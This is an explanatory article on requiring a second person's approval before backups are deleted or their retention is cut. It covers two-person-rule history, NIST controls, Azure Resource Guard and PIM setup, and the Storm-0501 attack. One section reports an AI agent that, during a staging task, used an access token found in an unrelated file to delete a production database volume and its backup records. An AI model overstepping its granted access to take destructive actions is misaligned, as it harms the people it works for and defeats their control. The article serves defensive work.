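# Requiring a second person's approval to delete backups or shorten their retention

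## What second-person approval of backup deletion is, and where it comes from

Second-person approval of backup deletion is a security control that prevents a backup system from deleting backups, or weakening the settings that protect them, until someone other than the requester agrees. It is meant to stop one person, or an attacker with one stolen password, from destroying an organization's last means of recovery. Older arrangements of the same kind include bank vaults that need two keys and missile launches that need two officers.

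### Backups and the settings that guard them

A backup is a copy of data that an organization stores apart from the original so that it can restore the data after a disk failure, a bad software update or an attack. Backup software makes these copies on a schedule, and each run produces a recovery point, a saved state to which the organization can restore a system. A company that backs up its payroll server every night and keeps each copy for 90 days has about 90 recovery points. The 90 days are the retention period, which is how long the backup system keeps a recovery point before deleting it. A vault stores the recovery points and the settings that govern them.

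Organizations routinely delete backups because storage costs money and they may have a legal duty to erase personal data, so somebody needs permission to delete. Two settings limit the damage that someone with this permission can do. Soft delete keeps deleted backups recoverable for a fixed number of days. Immutability prevents anyone from changing or deleting a backup before a set date, and once an administrator locks it, nobody can switch it off.

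Soft delete and unlocked immutability give little protection against someone who also controls the settings. An administrator can turn off soft delete and then delete the backups. Less noticeably, they can cut the retention period from 90 days to one and wait. If the product applies the new period to existing recovery points, it will delete almost all of them and may log the deletions only as routine expiry.

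The danger is greatest where one administrator account manages both the production systems (those in daily use) and the vault. Whoever controls that account can destroy the data and its backups in the same session without exploiting a software flaw, because the account is authorized to issue every command involved. An extortionist who has encrypted a company's files has far more leverage if the company has nothing to restore from.

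### Mistakes, insiders and stolen credentials

Multi-person authorization is a technical rule that a protected operation runs only after someone other than the person asking for it (the requester) has approved it; the person who allows or refuses the request is the approver. A written policy that tells administrators to ask a colleague first doesn't qualify, because the delete command still works for anyone who doesn't ask. Vendors also call multi-person authorization multi-user authorization, four-eyes or the two-person rule. Some products require a quorum, meaning k approvals from a group of n approvers. In Microsoft's Azure Backup, the requester needs an extra permission on a separate resource, the Resource Guard.

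The rule answers three different threats, and it asks something different of the approver in each case.

An administrator may ask to delete the wrong backups by mistake, for example by confusing a retired test server with a production server that has a similar name. The request probably looks sincere because it is, so an approver will catch the error only by looking at the target and knowing what that server does.

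A malicious insider is harder to catch. Someone who has worked with the system for years knows what a normal request looks like and can give a plausible reason for a harmful deletion, so the approver has to be willing to doubt a colleague. The rule still makes the attack harder, because the insider must deceive or recruit a second person.

Second-person approval protects against a stolen or misused credential partly because one credential is no longer enough. A thief who has one administrator's password also needs a second account, or needs a real person to approve a request the administrator never made, which that person could discover by telephoning the administrator. The credential may also belong to a service account, which is an identity used by software, or be used by an AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and issuing commands.

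All three defenses weaken if the approver rubber-stamps requests, that is, approves them without checking whether they are right. The approver then accepts a request that names the wrong server or an insider's false justification, and a thief can get the second approval just by asking for it. The requirement still adds a delay and a second name in the log. The evidence on how often approvers examine requests comes from other fields.

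### Two keys, from bank vaults to computers

Popular accounts date the two-person rule to the Cold War. *Two-Person Control*, Pedersen's 2017 history for Sandia National Laboratories, found it in use a century earlier to guard valuables. In 1855 an English railway was carrying gold towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key. A thief got a wax impression of one key from an accomplice inside the company and made his own impression of the other, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. Pedersen attributes the failure to the handling of the keys rather than to the locks.

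Safe-deposit boxes had the same weakness. They were meant to open only with the customer's key and the company's key together, but in 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported that attendants were often "handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight. The committee was mostly concerned about liability, because a company that allowed this would struggle to answer a customer who claimed a loss. The equivalent in a backup system is an administrator who also holds the approver's password or can reset it.

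Banking history also shows that dividing a power between two people does not help against someone who can compel both. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An insider had told the robbers which two, and they poured a flammable liquid over the guards until they gave in. In Belfast in 2004, Pedersen recounts, a gang threatened the families of two Northern Bank employees who held vault keys, and left with £26.5 million.

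The idea entered the computer security literature in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. They argued that if a mechanism needs two keys, its owner can separate them and make different programs, organizations or individuals responsible for them. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. All three threaten backups, since an administrator can pick the wrong server, a thief can pose as an administrator, and an insider can abuse their access. The protection depends entirely on separating the keys, because two keys held by the same person give no more protection than one.

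Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a user who wants a file to change "only if two users agree", a rule that the standard facilities of the time could not express. Backup products now offer a version of this rule as a setting.

### What a missile crew has that an approval button lacks

The best-known form of the rule applies to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force (2020) describes its "two-person concept" as a way to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something wrong or unauthorized to a weapon. The 2013 wording, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, was more absolute and aimed to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" do so. The current instruction requires each team member to hold a reliability certification, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.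 A member who sees one must stop it at once.

The instruction also requires personnel to report a violation whenever a lone individual has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not any tampering took place. By that standard, an organization in which one account can delete every backup is in violation even if nobody misuses it.

The launch procedure for the Minuteman, an American land-based nuclear missile, shows the concept at work. National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* sets out the historical drill:

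1. A coded message came over a speaker to the two officers in the launch control center, and they verified that it was authentic.
2. They opened a small red safe. It had two locks, and each officer could open only one of them.
3. Each took a launch key from the safe and inserted it in his own console.
4. The commander called out the codes, and the deputy verified and repeated them.
5. They turned their keys in unison, in switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both.
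6. A second "vote" had to come from another control center or from an airborne command post.

The hardware has changed since. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, a Minuteman III crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, and a launch requires votes from two crews.

The missile officers are in the same room at the same time, so each can watch the other and interfere. An approver who receives a notification and presses a button may do so hours after the requester wrote the request, between two meetings, and can't see what the requester is doing.

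Each officer can also verify the order. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), both crew members had to authenticate an execution order before starting a launch command. They used sealed authenticators, codes already stored in the center, so neither had to take the other's word. This is close to an independent check, in which the second person judges the facts without first being given the first person's answer. It isn't fully independent, because the deputy repeats codes that the commander has just read aloud. An approver who has only the requester's description of a deletion can check that description but not the facts behind it.

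The 12-foot separation prevents either officer from acting for the other, however willing or careless the other may be. Software has no such physical separation. The requester's and approver's accounts may be open on the same laptop, and one administrator may control both. Any separation has to come from how the organization sets up its accounts.

The missile rules also let people who had not been asked for approval stop a command, a safeguard that approval systems often omit. If a single control center issued a launch command while others were operating, the 1996 rules gave the others time to notice and inhibit it, at least 30 minutes on some versions of the system and six hours on another.

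Missile launch officers have an easier job in one respect than someone approving a backup deletion. The officers check whether an order is authentic by seeing if a code matches, and they don't have to decide whether the launch is wise. The approver has to judge whether the deletion itself is right, and there is no code that settles that.

Launch officers have also broken the missile rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two cases in one year in which officers left the blast door of their control center open while one of them slept, although the rules required both to be awake. If screened and trained officers sometimes break a rule around nuclear weapons, an IT department should expect its staff to do so sometimes too.

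### The NIST control for deleting backups

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal computer systems, includes the rule as a formal control for backups in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from which organizations select the measures they need. The control, CP-9(7), is an enhancement of the general control on system backup. myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction* reproduces its text, which says organizations are to "enforce dual authorization for the deletion or destruction of" whatever backup information they specify.

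The guidance attached to that sentence also requires the two people carrying out the task to have the skill or expertise to determine whether the proposed deletion reflects the organization's policies and procedures. A manager who can press "approve" but cannot tell a test vault from a production vault does not qualify. No one can qualify if the organization has no written policy on how long it keeps backups, because there is nothing to judge the deletion against. NIST suggests rotating the duty among other individuals to reduce the risk of collusion, but everyone in the rotation then needs the same expertise.

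CP-9(7) covers deletion and destruction. It does not explicitly cover shortening retention or turning off soft delete, though either can lead to the same loss. An organization that wants a second person to approve those changes can use AC-3(2), the catalogue's general dual-authorization control, which applies to privileged commands and any other actions the organization chooses. A related control, AU-9(5), covers moving or deleting audit records. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* gives the guidance for AU-9(5), under which the mechanism must require "the approval of two authorized individuals" before it executes.

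No NIST baseline requires a second approval for deleting backups. The baselines are the sets of controls that NIST assigns to low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. All three include the basic backup control, and the moderate and high baselines also include testing and encryption of backups, but none includes CP-9(7). NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* marks no baseline for the general control, AC-3(2), either. A high-impact federal system can therefore meet its baseline even if one administrator can delete all its backups.

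The assumptions behind the baselines explain part of this. NIST states that the baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time), and that organizations facing either will probably need additional controls. Dual authorization is an obvious candidate. But this does not fully explain the omission, because an honest administrator who picks the wrong server is neither an insider threat in the usual sense nor an advanced attacker.

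Organizations can choose to add the control through a process NIST calls tailoring. For organizations too small to separate duties, NIST mentions more frequent auditing, targeted training and stronger personnel screening as substitutes. These may deter a bad deletion or reveal it afterwards, but they don't stop the command from running.

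## Deciding which operations need a second person

If an organization requires a second person's approval only for the "deletion or destruction" named in NIST's control, one administrator can still cause the loss of recovery points by other means. The command may have a name like "update policy" or "remove storage", and the recovery points may not disappear until the following night. It is safer to choose operations by their effects than by their command names, and to include any that could leave the organization with fewer usable recovery points, now or later.

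### Drawing up the list

1. Write down every place from which someone can change the backups: the web console, the command line, the programming interface (API), the storage underneath and the system that assigns permissions.
2. For each operation available there, ask whether it could make a recovery point disappear or become unreadable, or prevent the schedule from creating one, even if nobody did anything further.
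3. Ask also whether the operation removes something that would have prevented or reversed such a loss, such as soft delete.
4. Look up when the loss takes effect and how long anyone has to reverse it.
5. Mark the operation for approval, or make it unavailable by locking the setting or withholding the permission. Leave everything else free.
6. Go through a real incident command by command and see which ones the list would have missed.

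Most products offer some version of these operations:

| Operation | How it can lose recovery points |
|---|---|
| Deleting backups or a vault | Immediately, or when the soft-delete window ends |
| Shortening retention | Existing points pass the new age limit |
| Backing up less often | Fewer new points, and in some products the loss of old ones |
| Stopping protection | No new points, while old ones may go on expiring |
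| Turning off soft delete or immutability | Deletions become possible, or final |
| Removing storage | The backups on it go too |
| Changing users or roles | One person gains the power to run or approve the other operations |
| Changing or deleting encryption keys | The points remain but nobody can read them |
| Moving the system clock forward | Points reach their expiry date early |
| Changing the approval rule | One person can run every other operation in this table |

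All of these operations need approval unless the organization has made them impossible. For everyday accounts, withholding the permission is often easier than requiring approval. Azure's built-in Backup Operator role, for example, lets staff do everything a backup contributor does except remove backups and manage policies, according to Microsoft.

Step 1 includes the underlying storage and servers because an approval rule inside the backup product does not restrict someone who can access them directly. Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization* warns that the feature cannot protect the backup infrastructure if an attacker has compromised the backup server.

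### Why shortening retention is a deletion

Lowering the retention period has the same result as deleting every recovery point older than the new limit.

If an administrator cuts the payroll server's retention period to 7 days, only the seven newest of its 90 daily recovery points are still within the limit. The backup system will remove the other 83 at its next clean-up, although nobody has issued a delete command.

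Microsoft confirms that Azure Backup applies a new retention period to existing recovery points. If a product instead kept existing points for their original period, the number of points would stay at 90 for the first week, then fall by one a day and reach seven on day 90. The organization would end up with the same number of points, but it would have three months to notice the change.

Rubrik, which sells a lock against shortening retention, says attackers try it when they find that the backups are immutable. A vendor has an interest in stressing the threat, but people also lose backups this way by accident. In *Retention of weekly backup point*, Potthast (2026), an Azure customer, reported cutting the retention of weekly backups from 52 weeks to 12 without realizing that the older ones would be deleted. Potthast had also added 36 months of monthly retention and expected it to preserve one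 of the weekly backups from each month, but it did not. A Microsoft moderator replied that nobody could restore the expired backups. An approver who saw only the 36 months might have thought the change increased retention.

How long anyone has to reverse a retention cut depends on when the clean-up runs and whether soft delete keeps points that expire this way. According to Microsoft, the clean-up for Azure virtual machines typically runs once every 24 hours, so without soft delete the 83 points would be gone within about a day. The cut in the example is the deepest one available for these machines, because seven days is the shortest daily retention their policies accept.

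If someone shortens the retention period for payroll backups, soft delete lets an administrator recover the ones that would otherwise be lost. Microsoft's *Configure and manage soft delete in Azure Backup* explains that the affected recovery points become soft-deleted within 24 hours and that raising the retention period again restores them. They stay recoverable for 14 days by default, and customers can extend this to 180. On the default setting, the payroll backups can be recovered for only about 15 days after the change, so an organization that reviews its backup policies once a month could easily miss the deadline.

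Soft delete does not cover the log recovery points of SQL Server and SAP HANA databases, which let an administrator restore a database to a moment between its larger backups. It also does not cover operational backups of Azure Files shares, which are kept outside the vault. Potthast's lost backups were of Azure Files shares, which may be why there was nothing to recover.

An attacker can also shorten the soft-delete window before cutting retention. Azure applies the window in force at the time of deletion, so reducing it from 180 days to 14 leaves 166 fewer days for recovery. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* lists this among the changes a vault administrator can make alone and immediately if the vault has no approval rule.

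Retention often depends on more than one setting, so a list of operations that need approval will miss some reductions if it covers only changes to "retention days". Commvault's *Dual Approval for Retention and Copy Configuration Changes* also counts a change from infinite to finite retention, and a switch from keeping daily full backups to keeping only weekly ones. In Azure, someone can shorten a server's retention without editing its policy by moving the server to another policy with a shorter period, so the list should cover replacing a policy as well as editing one.

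### Operations that look like maintenance

Changes to the backup schedule in Azure should require a second person's approval. When a schedule changes from daily to weekly, the service removes the existing daily recovery points, and after a later failure the organization might lose up to a week of work instead of a day. This applies even to immutable vaults, which block reductions in retention but still allow schedule changes, according to Microsoft.

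Stopping protection ends new backups and either deletes the existing ones, which is destructive, or keeps them. Keeping them is still risky because the newest recovery point keeps getting older. After a month, the organization can restore its payroll server only to its state a month earlier. If the product keeps backups only as long as the policy allows, the existing recovery points also continue to expire.

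Even resuming protection can remove backups, because Azure then applies the retention rules again. If protection for the payroll server were paused for four months, all 90 of its recovery points would be past their 90-day limit when backups resumed. Before resuming after a long pause, an administrator should check for expired points and ask for approval if there are any.

Deleting the protected machine is easy to overlook because it isn't a backup operation. Microsoft warns that if someone deletes an Azure virtual machine without first stopping its protection, new backups stop but the item still appears as "Healthy". Existing recovery points expire on schedule until only the last one remains.

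Turning off soft delete can itself destroy backup data. Microsoft's *About enhanced soft delete for Azure Backup* states that disabling the setting immediately purges data that someone has already deleted. Azure has since begun to enforce soft delete, and its portal no longer lets users turn it off for the main type of vault. In regions where the enforcement is still in preview, though, a script can still turn it off through older versions of the API.

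Rules requiring a second person's approval often omit changes to encryption keys. In *Feature request*, a Veeam user, Sorrentino, pointed out that the product's four-eyes rule did not appear to cover these changes, and a product manager answered that Veeam had introduced the rule mainly for deletions. Replacing a key is often good practice, so the approver needs to check that the organization will keep the old key for as long as it keeps backups that depend on it.

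The system clock matters only if the backup software decides when backups expire using a clock that an administrator can set. On such a system, moving the date forward by 90 days makes all 90 of the payroll server's recovery points look expired. Customers of a cloud backup service generally cannot change the provider's clock. An organization that runs its own backup servers should find out which clock its product uses and treat the server's time source as part of the backup system.

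The approval rule itself needs protection, because an attacker who can switch it off can then delete the backups. An attacker could also defeat the rule by lowering the number of approvals, adding an account to the approver group, resetting an approver's password or taking an operation off the protected list. For Azure, Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* lists removing the protection and disabling soft delete as operations that customers cannot exempt.

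### What to leave free

Operations that can only add recovery points or keep them longer should not need a second person. These include lengthening retention, backing up more often, adding a server to the schedule, running an extra backup and turning on soft delete. Longer retention costs more and may conflict with a duty to erase personal data, but a budget alert or a periodic review can deal with those problems. Routine expiry should not need a second person either, because whoever approved a 90-day retention policy has already agreed to let the backup system delete recovery points after 90 days.

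Locking immutability is a borderline case. It protects recovery points, so it passes the test in step 2, but nobody can undo it. An organization that locks a vault with the wrong retention period must keep paying to store the backups until they expire, which is reason enough to have a second person check the setting first.

Requiring approval for every change to a backup system would delay harmless work, and the heavy load may make approvers less careful. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month, ten of which could lose a recovery point. Requiring approval for all 200 would give the approvers about ten requests every working day, 19 out of 20 of them harmless. Requiring it only for those ten would give them one request every two working days. If each request waits three hours, the waits would total 600 hours a month in the first case and 30 in the second.

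Requiring approval for too many operations can slow down a recovery. In Azure, administrators restore recovery points lost to a retention cut by raising the retention period again. If that change also needed approval, an administrator who discovered the cut on the last day of the soft-delete window would have to find an approver before the window closed.

### Testing the list against Storm-0501

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money from organizations. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes the group's attack on a large enterprise with several subsidiaries. The group already controlled part of the internal network when it found a service account with no second login factor that held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful role in the company's cloud directory. The group reset the account's password,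 registered its own second factor and eventually signed in to Azure.

From there the group gave itself the Owner role over all the subscriptions it could access (the units in which Azure groups and bills resources). It copied the data out and began deleting disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, storage accounts and the containers that group backups inside a vault. Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some deletions, so the group removed several of them and continued. Where an immutability policy remained in place, it encrypted the data with a new key and then tried to make the data unreadable by deleting the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the victim can restore the key within that time and decrypt the data.

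A Resource Guard could have delayed only the attack on the vault. Azure removes a backup container only after someone has deleted the backups in it, and a Resource Guard can protect that deletion. It could not have protected the snapshots, restore points or storage accounts, because Microsoft limits it to operations on backups in a vault. Storage accounts were the group's main target in every Azure attack that Microsoft investigated, so the command the group used most was one that a Resource Guard does not cover.

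Even the vault would have been safe only if the group could not approve its own request. If the Resource Guard had been in any of the same subscriptions, the group's Owner role would have covered it, and the group could have used that role to give itself the missing permission. Microsoft rates a Resource Guard in a separate tenant (a separate directory with its own accounts) as the most isolated arrangement. But this group had already moved from one of the company's tenants to another through connected internal networks, so a separate tenant would have helped only if the group had no such path into it.

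Requiring approval to grant the Owner role would have applied earlier in the attack and covered far more, since the deletions depended on that grant. A Global Administrator would have had to be unable to bypass this approval too. Removing locks and assigning new encryption keys should also require approval, and a list of commands that delete backups would have missed both. No rule about backups would have stopped the group from copying the data, so it could have used the copy to threaten the company even if every recovery point had survived.

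### Testing the list against the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent used a single command to delete the company's production database, which PocketOS kept with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway stores a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

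Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts: the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine, and the API carried out the deletion immediately. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API had no such window until Railway added one after the incident.

Crane and Abdelwahab gave different accounts of the backups. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the volume that was deleted, so they were lost too, leaving a copy three months old. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the database. He said the command had also deleted the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable, but Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite. Before PocketOS got its data back, its customers spent a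 Saturday serving people whose bookings they couldn't see.

Requiring a second person's approval could have stopped this command if the rule applied to the API and not just the dashboard, which the agent never used. The rule would also have had to cover deleting a volume, which deleted the backups too but would not appear on a list of commands with "backup" in their names.

An approver might not have refused the request. The agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, and a request saying so would have sounded reasonable to anyone who did not check which systems used the volume. Requiring approval also would not have stopped the agent from finding and using the token. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, so limiting its permissions to that purpose would have prevented the agent from using it to delete the volume.

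Other commands could have destroyed the same data without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, describes losing a production database to a command run inside the database itself and asks for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply on Railway's forum was that the safeguards for deleted volumes did not apply because the volume was intact. Requiring approval to delete volumes would not have stopped that command, and requiring approval to delete backups would not have helped because the customer had no backups of their own on the platform.

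## Setting up Resource Guard in Azure Backup

A Resource Guard is a separate Azure resource that an administrator links to one or more vaults. Without one, a user needs permission only on the vault to delete backups. Once a vault is linked to a Guard, the user also needs permission on the Guard for any protected operation. Azure Resource Manager, the service that handles management commands in Azure, checks the user's roles and rejects the command if the permission on the Guard is missing.

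The second person grants the requester a role on the Guard rather than approving the deletion itself. The requester runs the command, and the role then expires or someone withdraws it. The control's main weakness is that the requester can run more than one command while the role lasts.

According to Journey of the Geek's *Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard*, an independent walkthrough, a vault has to be in the same subscription as the virtual machines it backs up. Whoever becomes Owner of that subscription can therefore destroy both the machines and their backups. The Resource Guard can be in another subscription or tenant, where that Owner may have no rights.

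Azure has two types of vault, and the instructions differ slightly between them. *Azure Backup* (Raghuvanshi, 2022) announced the feature's general release for Recovery Services vaults, which hold virtual machine backups. Microsoft added support for Backup vaults, which hold some newer kinds of workload, in October 2023 (Microsoft, *Generally Available*, 2023).

### Who holds which role

The set-up needs a backup administrator, who runs the vault, and a security administrator, who owns the Guard. Three built-in roles on the Guard divide the work between them ("MUA" stands for multi-user authorization):

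| Role on the Guard | What the holder can do | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | See the Guard and link a vault to it | Backup administrator, permanently |
| Backup MUA Operator | Run protected operations on linked vaults | Backup administrator, for an approved period only |
| Backup MUA Admin | Create, change and delete Guards | Security administrator |

The security administrator must never lend Backup MUA Admin. According to Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Storage*, that role lets its holder update or delete the Guard. A requester who borrowed it for an hour could remove deletions from the list of protected operations, and the change would remain after the role expired. The general Contributor role also lets its holder delete the Guard, but Microsoft's 2023 announcement told customers to lend it, and Microsoft's PowerShell command reference, *Unlock-AzDataProtectionResourceGuardOperation*,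 still does. Anyone following older instructions should lend Backup MUA Operator instead.

The Backup MUA Admin role lets the security administrator read role assignments but not create them. To grant someone a role temporarily, the administrator also needs a role such as Owner or User Access Administrator on the Resource Guard.

### From creating the Guard to withdrawing the role

The steps in Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* run as follows:

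1. The security administrator registers the providers Microsoft.RecoveryServices and Microsoft.DataProtection in the subscriptions that contain the vault and the Guard. Journey of the Geek skipped this for the second provider and got an error message that didn't explain the problem.
2. The security administrator creates the Guard in the same region as the vault. An organization with vaults in three regions needs at least three Guards.
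3. They choose the operations to protect and write a description of how to request access. Azure displays the description in every linked vault, where a blocked administrator will see it.
4. They give the backup administrator the Reader role on the Guard. If the Guard is in another tenant, they first add the backup administrator there as a guest.
5. The backup administrator opens the vault's properties, selects the Guard under "Multi-User Authorization" and saves.
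6. When a protected operation becomes necessary, the backup administrator asks for Backup MUA Operator.
7. The security administrator, or an approver they have named, grants the role for a limited time.
8. The backup administrator runs the operation, signing in to the Guard's tenant first if it is a different one.
9. The role expires at the end of the period. If the security administrator granted it by hand with no end date, they have to remember to remove it.

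The ninth step is the easiest to forget. A backup administrator who keeps the role can continue to run every protected operation alone, and nothing in the vault will look different. Microsoft therefore advises setting start and end dates on every assignment and reviewing active assignments periodically.

### The operations a Guard protects

For a Recovery Services vault, the Guard can protect eleven operations. Two are mandatory. The security administrator can exclude any of the other nine.

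| Operation | Can it be excluded? | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling soft delete or other security features | No | Protected |
| Removing the Guard's protection from a vault | No | Protected |
| Stopping protection and deleting the backups | Yes | Protected |
| Editing a policy to shorten retention or back up less often | Yes | Protected |
| Moving an item to a policy with either effect | Yes | Protected |
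| Stopping backups but keeping existing ones | Yes | Protected |
| Disabling immutability | Yes | Protected |
| Changing encryption settings | Yes | Protected |
| Getting the security PIN for the agent that backs up on-premises machines | Yes | Protected |
| Deleting the registration of an on-premises server, with its backups | Yes | Protected |
| Restoring | Yes | Not protected |

The defaults cover most of the dangerous operations a backup administrator can run inside the vault, including switching to a policy with shorter retention. The policy entries apply to shorter retention and less frequent backups, so lengthening retention should not need an approver.

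A security administrator might exclude deletion from a Resource Guard's approval requirement because staff retire test servers every week. The exclusion would apply to every vault linked to that Guard, including production vaults. A separate Guard for the test vaults avoids this. Even if someone excluded all nine optional operations, a single administrator still couldn't turn off soft delete, so most deleted backups would remain recoverable for a while. But nobody would have reviewed the deletion beforehand, and someone would have to notice it before the recovery period ended.

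Microsoft recommends requiring approval for restores, because a restore can expose sensitive data to whoever performs it. This can delay an urgent recovery, since an administrator trying to bring back the payroll server has to find an approver first. An organization that turns this on should have an approver it can reach at any hour.

The security administrator has less choice with Backup vaults and can exclude only one protected operation, deleting a backup instance (the backups of one protected item).

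### Who could defeat each placement

Identifying which single account could bypass each of the three possible Resource Guard placements is more useful than Microsoft's rating of how well each one isolates the two administrators.

| Where the Guard is | Who could defeat it alone |
|---|---|
| Same subscription as the vault | Any Owner, Contributor or User Access Administrator of that subscription |
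| Different subscription, same tenant | Anyone with such a role over both subscriptions, or a Global Administrator of the tenant |
| Different tenant | Anyone who controls a suitable account in the second tenant as well as the first |

If the Resource Guard is in the same subscription as the vault, a subscription Owner can assign themselves Backup MUA Operator on the Guard and run protected operations. A subscription Contributor can run them without another role assignment, because the Contributor role also applies to the Guard and is sufficient. The Guard still restricts a backup administrator who has at most Reader on it, including any roles inherited from the subscription. It can therefore catch that person's mistakes or stop a thief who has only their password.

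A second subscription keeps those people out, as long as none of them has such a role there. It doesn't stop a Global Administrator, who can take the Owner role over every subscription in the tenant, as Storm-0501 did. An attacker with that account could then remove the approval requirement or assign the role.

Microsoft's training material recommends putting the Resource Guard in a different subscription, while its best-practice guidance recommends a different tenant, so that credentials stolen in the production tenant are not enough to delete backups. A second tenant takes more work to run and test. The extra work is worthwhile if the organization wants protection against the theft of its most powerful accounts, but probably not if its main worry is that someone will select the wrong server by mistake.

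A Guard in a second tenant is also less isolated if its owner signs in with an account from the first. In Journey of the Geek's lab, the owner was a guest in the second tenant, and the owner's account came from the same on-premises directory as the backup administrator's. That was adequate for a demonstration, but in production an attacker who controlled the first tenant might reset the owner's password, sign in as the owner and grant the role. The people who own the Guard and approve requests need accounts that exist only in the second tenant, with their own passwords and second factors.

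### Approval through Privileged Identity Management

A security administrator can grant and remove the Backup MUA Operator role by hand, but Microsoft recommends using Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a service that grants roles for a limited time when they are needed. The security administrator makes the backup administrator "eligible" for the role, which gives no access by itself. The backup administrator requests activation through PIM, which removes the role when the time runs out.

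PIM grants every request automatically unless someone selects "Require approval to activate" and names the approvers. Without that setting, the role still expires and the log still records the request, but no second person approves it.

A security administrator can fail to require approval by accident. PIM keeps separate settings for each role on each resource, and Microsoft confirms that settings on a subscription do not carry down to the resources in it. If the administrator requires approval on the subscription but makes the requester eligible for a role on the Resource Guard, the subscription's approval requirement does not apply to that role.

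The other problem is in Microsoft's instructions for Backup vaults, which have the security administrator make the backup administrator eligible for the Backup MUA Operator role but then set up approvers for the Contributor role. Following them literally would leave Backup MUA Operator with no approver, and PIM would grant it to anyone eligible who asked.

**Approvers.** An approver doesn't need any role, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. This makes it easy to appoint someone from outside the backup team, but that person may be unable to open the vault and see what a deletion would remove. Giving approvers the view-only Backup Reader role on the vaults lets them check.

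Microsoft advises naming at least two approvers. The first one to respond decides the request, according to Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. If one approver has doubts and is still investigating when another approves the request, the requester gets the role.

**Justification.** The security administrator can require the requester to enter a reason and a ticket number. PIM doesn't check the number against any ticketing system, so it accepts invented ones. The approver can also enter a justification. In Microsoft's sample of an approval sent through the API, this is "Trusted User", which describes the requester but doesn't justify a deletion. The requester's reason and the approver's justification both go into the audit log, according to Practical 365's *Don’t Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight*, so an investigator can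 read them later.

Approvers have a fixed 24 hours to answer a request. If they don't answer in time, the requester has to submit a new one. The security administrator sets the maximum length of an activation, from one to 24 hours.

PIM doesn't let requesters approve their own requests, even when they are on the approver list, as a customer who received the error "Request doesn't allow Self-Approval" was told in Microsoft Q&A (2025). But PIM compares accounts, so someone with two accounts can request from one and approve from the other. Microsoft's training material allows one person to act as both administrators this way in small organizations. Separate accounts can stop a thief who has only one of the passwords, but not a malicious insider who has both. They are also unlikely to catch an honest administrator's mistake, because the same person is likely to repeat it when approving.

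PIM can require multifactor authentication, such as a code from a phone, before it activates a role. It may skip the prompt if the user has already passed one in the same session, so an attacker who has taken over that session might never see it. Administrators can use an access policy to require a new sign-in for each activation, although a second activation within ten minutes doesn't need one.

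A service account, which Azure calls a service principal, can't request the role through PIM. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management* states that service principals can't be eligible for Azure roles. An administrator can give one an active assignment with an end date, but the role then works as soon as the assignment starts, with no request for anyone to review. Service principals can't approve requests either, at least for group membership, according to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*.

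For backup scripts, Microsoft recommends the more limited Backup Operator role on the vault. If a script must delete backups, it can stop before the deletion and leave that step to a person who has requested the role required for it. If an AI agent works through an employee's signed-in account, however, PIM treats its request as the employee's.

### What a two-hour grant makes possible

Microsoft's training material states that attempting a protected operation generates an approval request with context about the operation. According to the configuration guide, however, the attempt fails with an error, and the backup administrator then goes to PIM to request a role. The approver learns only what the requester chose to type about the deletion. After approval, the backup administrator can perform protected operations "for the requested period".

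The Backup MUA Operator role is broad. It allows its holder to read role assignments and to perform every read and every action under Microsoft.DataProtection, the Guard's resource provider. Its definition doesn't specify a vault, server or type of operation.

Suppose one Guard protects three vaults, called Test, Finance and Files. A backup administrator has the Backup Contributor role on all three and asks for two hours to "delete the backups of the retired test server". An approver checks that the server really is retired and agrees at 14:00. The administrator deletes the backups by 14:10. For the remaining 110 minutes, the two sets of permissions together produce these results:

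| What the administrator tries next | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the payroll server's backups in Finance | Succeeds |
| Cut payroll retention from 90 days to 7 | Succeeds, and 83 recovery points pass their limit |
| Disable unlocked immutability on Files | Succeeds |
| Remove the Guard's protection from all three vaults | Succeeds |
| Change the Guard's list of operations, or delete the Guard | Fails, because that takes Backup MUA Admin or Contributor |
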